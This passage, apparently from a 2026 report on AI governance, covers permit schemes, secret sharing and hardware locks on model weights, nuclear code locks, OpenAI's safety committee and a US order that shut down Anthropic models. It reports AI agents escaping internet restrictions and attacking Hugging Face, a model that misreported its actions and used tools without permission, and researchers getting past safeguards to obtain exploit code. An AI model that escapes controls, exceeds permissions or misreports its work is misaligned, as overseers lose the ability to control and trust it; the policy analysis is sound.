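By this reasoning, a quick recall is enough for most faults in a customer-service model, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because shutting down the servers doesn't take back instructions the model has already given. As with short and long compute licences, the effect of inaction depends on the system. If the body does nothing, safe models stay blocked under prior approval, while dangerous ones stay in use under recall.

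A permit that expires combines the two. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, work out a version for AI agents, in which the people an agent affects decide each period whether it may keep running. Each person has a budget of voting points to spend for or against the agent. If the people on one side spend c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Taking square roots gives more weight to many modest contributions than to one large one. Five supporters who spend 4 points each have a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 points has 36. The agent may start if the supporters' lead, here 64, reaches a set margin. It can continue with a smaller margin, so that it doesn't switch on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly. The agent also needs a separate safety certificate, which caps how much compute it can use. Without the certificate,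 it stops regardless of its support.

Chandra and colleagues are right to exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from the scheme, because popularity is a poor guide to such risks. In those cases, safety depends entirely on whoever issues the safety certificate. The separate thresholds for starting and continuing could still be useful in an expert body's permits.

### How several people can hold one key

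Splitting a release key among several holders, as some proposals do for chip licences, helps if one of them is bribed or loses their part. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

The secret is the line's height at x = 0, which no holder receives. The first, second and third holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. If the first and third holders combine their points, they can calculate that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. One holder alone can't work out the secret, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0.

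With ordinary numbers, a share can still reveal something about the secret. A holder whose share is 10, and who knows that the slope is a positive whole number, can tell that the secret is below 10. Real systems therefore use arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock. On a clock numbered 0 to 10, the three shares become 10, 2 and 5. The first two holders calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on this clock, then subtract 3 from 10 to get the secret, 7, as before. A share of 10 alone reveals nothing, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits it with exactly one slope. A real key works the same way, with numbers up to 78 digits long.

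The designer can require three holders by replacing the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The method works for any number of required holders, and the right number depends on who the holders are.

Secret sharing protects a key only while the shares stay apart. Whoever creates the shares knows the key, though the holders can avoid this by generating it jointly. A greater problem is that when two holders combine their shares to recover the key, anyone who sees the result can use it without them from then on. Threshold cryptography, an extension of the method, lets each holder do part of the decryption with their own share, so nobody sees the full key. But decryption still produces a readable file of weights, which the developer can copy and run for years.

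### What the hardware must add

The key can control release more than once only if the weights stay unreadable outside the chips that run them. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in small devices, shows how to deliver a key to a chip without exposing it to any software.

1. The manufacturer burns a private key into the chip and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only this chip can read.
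2. The developer encrypts the weights with a second key, made for this model.
3. The developer encrypts the model key for the chip, together with a fingerprint of the program allowed to use it.
4. The chip's secure enclave checks the program against the fingerprint and puts the model key straight into the decryption circuit.
5. The circuit decrypts the weights on their way from memory to the processor.

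In *Tessera*, the developer makes and keeps the model key. The outside body or the holders of a split key would have a veto only if they took over the third step and the developer had never had the key or a readable copy of the weights. Protection therefore has to begin during training, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues want the chips themselves to encrypt the weights.

The hardware must also enforce the withdrawal of a permit. Otherwise, the owner could keep running the model after the permit expired by restoring a state saved before then or moving a working copy to another machine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists protection against both among the functions that secure hardware must provide. According to the paper, present enclaves can govern smaller models but do not yet fully protect the large numbers of graphics chips that frontier models run on.

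*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft security standard, would instead protect whole rooms of computers. All work that needs the weights, including training, would take place in isolated networks that run only authorised software and limit how much data can leave. At a limit of one megabyte a second, stealing a terabyte of weights over the network would take about twelve days, even if the thief used all the available bandwidth. But if the developer runs the room and authorises the software, these controls prevent theft without restraining the developer. To restrain the developer, an outside body would need a say in which software is authorised.

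None of these controls is close to ready for the most sensitive uses or the most capable state attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers existing enclaves insufficient for highly sensitive national-security uses and calls for stronger hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

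*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also considers ways to share control that depend less on secure chips. The parties could compute on weights that stay encrypted or divided among them, or each could hold a different part of the model so that nobody can run it alone. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much retraining a party with the original training data would need to rebuild the missing part of image-recognition and video-game systems. The difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on how many weights it contained, and rebuilding was harder for the game-playing systems. Splitting might work where training is very expensive, but a frontier developer already has the data and chips, so it is the party best able to rebuild the missing part.

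### The code locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has long separated authority over nuclear weapons from custody of them. Permissive action links prevent the unit that stores a weapon from arming it until higher command sends the code.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the US nuclear weapons in Europe, after American inspectors had found allied aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey loaded with working US nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier. Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that the order was mainly meant to keep control of weapons that allies held or an invading army might capture, rather than to stop rogue American officers.

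Many commanders resisted the locks because they feared that a faulty one would disable a weapon in wartime. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took the order as an insult. Commanders came to accept the locks partly because they could then spread weapons among forward units without losing control of them. AI developers might accept an outside key for a similar reason, if it let them place a model in data centres where they would otherwise fear theft. Adoption was still slow, and in 1981 about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe had mechanical locks.

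Later versions of the lock disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock, and the weapon must then go back to the factory. A thief who wants to use a bomb has to defeat that bomb's lock, but someone who copies a model's weights before encryption can use them without the key, so the nuclear comparison makes the cryptographic key seem more secure than it is.

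The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always work when the President authorises its use and never otherwise. These requirements conflict because each added lock can fail and prevent authorised use. A body that licenses AI faces the same conflict between keeping permitted services running and blocking forbidden ones.

### The eight zeros

The Minuteman nuclear missiles show how an organisation can keep a lock on the weapons it operates but make the lock ineffective. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000, and that the crews knew it. By his account, the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. Bellovin points out that the code wasn't strictly a permissive action link, because it controlled the missile and not the warhead.

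When the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about this, the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) answered with Air Force manuals. A 1973 manual shows the code switches normally set to eight zeros, and the launch checklist has no step for entering another code. A 1978 manual adds that step.

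Blair also quotes an official history from 1977, which describes removing the unlock code from the launch centres so that crews would need to receive it from outside. This makes the denial hard to believe. Where the code was kept also matters more than its digits, because an outside authority cannot withhold a code that is already in the launch centre.

Accounts differ on why the practice ended. Bellovin credits Blair's warnings to Congress. Blair points to a plan to save money by letting one of the two crew members sleep on duty, which required a technical safeguard to replace that person's watchfulness. To prevent one person from launching alone, the system required two people to turn keys several metres apart within seconds of each other, but Bellovin reports having read that crews worked out how one person could turn both with a spoon and some string.

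Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. The crew therefore depends on an authority outside its unit. But the President alone can order a launch, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains, and no second keyholder can refuse. The codes therefore prevent a crew from acting without the President but don't protect against a bad decision by the President.

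### Where a release key stops working

A key that the developer needs only for release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because it doesn't restrict training or internal use. Model locking, by design, doesn't restrict testing either.

The body could require its key for every use of the model, including internal use. Researchers would then need permission even to test whether the model is safe, and a slow body would delay safety work as well as other work. As a compromise, the hardware could permit a fixed amount of internal use each week. Chandra and colleagues mention a gate inside a laboratory as one application of their scheme. However, testing an agent thoroughly means letting it work at length on realistic tasks, so an allowance large enough for good tests would also be large enough for a good deal of research. The body would therefore have to monitor what the model was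 doing as well as how much it was used.

Publishing the weights ends the body's control. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) contrasts sharing weights, which recipients can copy, with letting people query a model on the owner's servers, where the owner can enforce rules and withdraw access. The decision to permit publication is therefore irreversible. *AI Security Priorities* notes that someone with the weights could also remove the safeguards. A body that approves models for six months at a time needs a separate and much stricter procedure for publication.

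Even where withdrawing a model is technically easy, it becomes disruptive once customers depend on it. The voting rule in *Resourced Authority* shows how this dependence can make an agent harder to stop. If the five supporters become ten and each still spends 4 points, their support rises from 100 to (10 × 2)² = 400. One opponent would have to spend 400 points to match them. Customers who have built their business on an agent have a strong reason to vote for it, so a popular agent becomes harder to stop as it spreads, unless it loses its safety certificate.

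A body can prepare for this when it first grants the permit. It can limit the number of customers at the start and require the developer to keep an older, approved model ready as a replacement. If it later has to withdraw the permit, it can stop new sign-ups at once and give hospitals a few days to switch. A replacement only helps if it lacks the fault that led to the withdrawal, but successive models from one developer often share training data and methods.

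## Company oversight committees that can delay a release

A developer can also give some of its own directors a say over releases. This requires no new law or special chips, and directors can see evidence that a company would not show outsiders. But they may have other ties to the company they are supposed to check. The most developed example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a model's risks before release or to halt the release.

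### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, the same month that the company dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, so six of the nine original members worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

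The review led to a reorganisation that September. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. That wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

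In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) said the commitments would ensure, among other things, that OpenAI prioritised safety.

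Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition campaigning for OpenAI to keep to its charitable mission, describes the commitments. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. The committee belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe all of the company's board meetings.

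Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements still made those powers more secure. Before them, the board that had created the committee could presumably have abolished it. Now OpenAI would have to answer to two attorneys general if it did.

If the company released a model that the committee had refused, the Foundation could sue over the contract or replace the company's directors, and the attorneys general could try to enforce their agreements. The committee can't physically stop a release, because it doesn't hold a cryptographic key or control any chips. Its refusal works only if managers obey it or somebody else enforces it.

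The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a safety and security matter. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company needs approval for a risky training run or an internal test.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before a final review had also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

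The committee has used its power, which is better evidence than most AI oversight bodies can offer and meets part of the standard that Rosenbacke and colleagues set. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, gives no details of when or why the committee intervened. OpenAI launched well over a dozen models between the committee's reorganisation and the trial. In July 2025 Altman publicly postponed one of them, an open-weight model, to allow more safety tests, but nothing public connects that delay to the committee.

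Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has only asked for delays they didn't mind. A request to delay an important product when a competitor was about to launch one would help show which explanation is right, but we don't know whether either of the committee's formal requests was made in those circumstances.

The informal delays may matter more in practice. A director can delay a release by asking for more test results, without accusing anyone of recklessness or winning a vote. However, a committee that wants to avoid a confrontation might keep asking for data about a model it should refuse. It might also delay a safe model with questions that don't affect its decision. Since OpenAI publishes neither the questions nor the length of the delays, outsiders can't tell how often either mistake happens.

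### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, after classifying its cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in the company's safety policy. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that relays TechCrunch. The committee presumably approved the release, but no public account describes what it reviewed or whether it asked for changes. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's security incidents that summer, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

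Astra was a difficult case because OpenAI had no written standard for it. The company's Preparedness Framework is supposed to determine when a model is safe enough to release, but it specifies no safeguards for models at the critical level. It says that OpenAI will update the framework before any model reaches that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed Astra as critical without updating the framework first, and argues that the company was improvising its protections. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework.

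Without an agreed standard, a committee has to judge the company's safeguards as the company presents them, and managers can more easily dismiss a refusal as opinion. OpenAI said in 2024 that its committee would approve its safety framework, so the committee had grounds to insist on a new standard before the launch, but it is unknown whether it tried.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report that relays the *Wall Street Journal*, says that in tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often acted without the user's permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this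 might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain said that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only postponed it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release it. Both are partly right, because OpenAI dropped this version but will use the same base model for later ones (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

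The public evidence suggests that management made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Beaumont, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. Jain explained the decision, and none of these reports mentions the committee. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". The committee may have pressed for it in private, but we can't count this as the committee's third known request for a delay.

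OpenAI's managers stopped on their own, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos. They announced the decision at an awkward time, the day before the company's annual developer conference, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives the company credit for this but objects to relying on a company's discretion, as Hatheway does in the case of Mythos.

Another reason not to rely on this example is that GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also bad for customers. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Managers have much less commercial reason to hold back a model that serves its customers well but could help one of them attack someone else. An independent committee would be most useful in those cases, but no public evidence shows how OpenAI's committee handles them.

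### The members' other interests

Mostly the same people run the Foundation and the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from autumn 2026, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance".

OpenAI has a point, since directors who attend both boards hear about the company's plans early and can raise safety concerns before the company has spent much money. But those directors may also have to review a launch they have already approved as part of the company's strategy. They then have a legal duty to disregard the stockholders' interests, but nobody can check whether they do.

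In November 2025 the committee had four members, three of whom sat on both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody has left, company directors hold a majority, with three of the five seats.

Some directors also do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time of its review had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's ties matter most here because he has been on the committee from the start. He runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites court documents on his personal stake in Cerebras, a chipmaker that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreements.

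David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are also OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised their experience of combining innovation with disciplined governance. A faulty model could hurt a customer's business, but customers also benefit from getting better models sooner. OpenAI's own board decides whether ties like these compromise a director's independence.

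The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. It now holds $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays the *New York Times*. Much of this wealth is its stake in the company. If all of it were that stake, a halted release that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion. Even a director with no personal stake might hesitate to give up money that could pay for medical research.

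### Time, staff and expertise

All the committee's members serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

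Without its own staff, the committee depends on briefings from the people whose work it is judging. Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to notice a weak experiment, but they would need somebody else to repeat it. The 2025 agreements require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. That would help with the workload, but employees on loan from OpenAI would later return to managers whose product they might have delayed.

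A part-time committee also can't deal with emergencies. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Five people with other jobs might not have been able to meet in that time. The committee is better suited to planned releases, where the company can wait for an answer.

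Christiano's appointment strengthened the committee's expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed that he had joined its board and the committee, and that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, released on the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at about 15 percent. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

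A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* took his appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. His first public statement as a director doesn't support that, but the harder test will come when he disagrees with a decision that the committee keeps confidential. He asks the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do if a committee doesn't publish its decisions.

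He also remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest there, he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI, so his committee role leaves the government with less of his expertise.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain calls the two formal delays encouraging and rates OpenAI as compliant with the commitment to let the committee halt releases. But it argues that the Foundation may lack the staff and access to oversee the company properly. For example, the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents before some of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

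The coalition also worries about a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking this policy, but the policy is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. It mostly covers models OpenAI deploys externally, and it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level.

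Not For Private Gain describes this as a retreat. A more charitable explanation is that a company will put only its minimum commitments into a document it can be fined for violating, while keeping a stricter policy internally. But then the committee is largely responsible for making sure that managers follow the stricter policy.

Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only the Foundation. Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks early. *Our structure* had said that an existing director would give up a place on the company's board. OpenAI added a new person instead, so the number of directors who sit on both boards did not fall.

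OpenAI also promised to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, with the first due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when the coalition Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and news outlets do not seem to have covered one by early December. The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had intervened, what staff the committee had and how it learned of safety incidents.

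OpenAI's public answer is mostly about its intentions and the people it has appointed. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger, and that the attorneys general had helped strengthen the structure. This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI only wants compliant directors, but it doesn't address the lack of staff.

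California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the Foundation as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight".

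No court has yet ruled on these claims. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta's office relied on the committee when it allowed the restructuring, but a year later he is asking a judge to order changes directly. The complaint's headings cite California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the judge may never rule on whether the committee's right to halt a release is enforceable.

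OpenAI has a better argument about competition. In an essay in late November, it said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing the training of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. A company's own committee can't provide shared standards because it restrains only that company.

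### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had already tried to use a much greater power. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do this without the consent of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

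The decision lasted five days. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman returned as chief executive that Wednesday, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

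After a review, the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It criticised the board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders. It also concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. The episode is therefore better evidence about a board's power over managers than about its power to veto a release on safety grounds.

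The board's power failed because the employees it depended on could go elsewhere. Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ nearly everyone at OpenAI, so the directors risked running a company with hardly any staff. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put in doubt. The directors explained little of their reasoning, so employees had few reasons to accept the loss.

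A request to delay a model is much easier to accept because everyone keeps their job and their shares, and the company can still release the model later. This probably explains some of the difference between the revolt in 2023 and the lack of pushback that Kolter describes. But if managers defied the committee, one of the Foundation's main remedies would be to replace the company's directors, and the new directors could then dismiss the managers. The power to delay a release therefore depends partly on the power to dismiss managers, which failed in 2023. A long halt to an important model might provoke the same resistance.

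### The Deployment Safety Board

A company can test a model on the public without first bringing it to its reviewers. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for approval from Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft at first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

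OpenAI's own directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 account of Altman's dismissal, Altman told the directors that the joint board had cleared three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that it had cleared only one.

The joint board had no physical control over the model. Microsoft already had a copy and its own servers, so the board could prevent a test only if somebody told it in time and Microsoft agreed to wait. A director who had accepted Altman's account would have believed the reviews were taking place. OpenAI's present committee could face the same problem, because it too relies on the company to report what needs approval.

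### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trust has a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Their special class of shares lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors and is designed to let them elect a majority over time.

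The trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee, since they aren't also supposed to pursue the company's profits. But they don't directly control releases. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and another senior officer decide whether to deploy a model that reaches a new level of risk. Before deploying it, they must share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust. The trustees may therefore learn about a worrying release early enough to object, but too late to prevent it.

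To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace those they had elected and hope that the new ones acted differently. This might work in a disagreement that lasted a year, but it would be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic didn't say in its 2023 announcement how large that majority must be. This gives the company a way to remove trustees who behave unreasonably, but investors could also use it to remove trustees whose decisions cost them too much money.

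Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and left in 2024 to work for the US government. As a trustee, he had no veto but was more independent than he is now at OpenAI, where he votes on a committee that shares its veto power between him and company directors.

### Making a formal power usable

OpenAI's committee is the only one of these four bodies publicly known to have delayed a model on safety grounds. Part of its advantage is that it reviews models before each major release, so managers have to bring the model to the committee. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to work the same way, but Microsoft could test a model without it. A committee can guard against being bypassed by keeping its own list of models in training and use, and by asking engineers directly whether any are missing.

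An oversight committee could have both independence and power, though the two conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could give a release veto to people who are as financially independent as the trustees of Anthropic's trust. It would also have to give them their own budget and technical staff, and explain to employees and investors beforehand what a veto would mean. In 2023, OpenAI's employees learned of the board's most serious use of its power, the firing of Sam Altman, only after it had happened, and had a weekend to decide whether to side with him or the board.

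The committee could also make its record easier to judge without revealing many secrets. After each launch, it could publish how long the review took, whether it asked for changes and whether the company made them. If a delay turned out to be unnecessary, the committee could say so. Outsiders could then start to see whether it blocks too much or too little.

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale. Even if they do, the committee will find it harder to refuse a release. Once the company is publicly traded, halting a release could lower its share price the same day, and the committee's members would know this when they voted.

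## Governments as holders of the power to block a model

A government can bind every developer in its territory and punish any that refuse, while a company's committee can restrain only that company, and only while its managers cooperate. In the clearest example so far, a US government directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after releasing them. The government relied on an export law because no US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

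### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models. He had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared an earlier version would weaken America's lead over China. That version would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The final order allows up to 30 days.

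The review is for models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The order told several agencies to develop secret tests of this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days, then release it to "trusted partners" that the two sides choose together, and finally to everyone else.

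Developers can decline to take part. By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no ability to stop a launch. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) still expect some pressure to take part, since a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

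Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the executive order's voluntary approach but thought the order left too much to the NSA director. He warned that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over a contract (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

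### From launch to shutdown and back

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

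Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), and it switched the models off for everyone.

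The department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for some trusted partners to use Mythos. The organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees no longer needed a licence. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. Fable became available again the next day, after a nineteen-day absence.

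### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of software and technical information as well as goods. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in Texas explains a controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, the rules can treat this as an export to France. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the term about Mythos, so the department evidently thought that a foreigner who used the model in the United States could be receiving an export.

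This stretches the older idea of an export. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that export rules suit the transfer of an identifiable item, such as a file. Fable's customers sent it questions and received answers, but never had the weights. It is unclear whether the export would be the weights, the computation or the capability itself. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle the question. The November rule on renting chips raises a similar doubt, because it also applies export law to the use of a distant computer.

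Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card details and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. If a service had 10 million users in the United States, 5 percent of them were foreign nationals, and a hurried check missed a tenth of those, 50,000 people would still have access in breach of the order. Checking everyone's passport would have taken far longer than 90 minutes.

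Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration knew this and used a rule about foreigners to block Fable for Americans as well. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down", which supports that reading. But Anthropic chose the complete shutdown, and Reddie suggests that this may have served a political purpose too. By Anthropic's account, the directive didn't stop the company's American staff from using the models internally.

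### Two accounts of the danger

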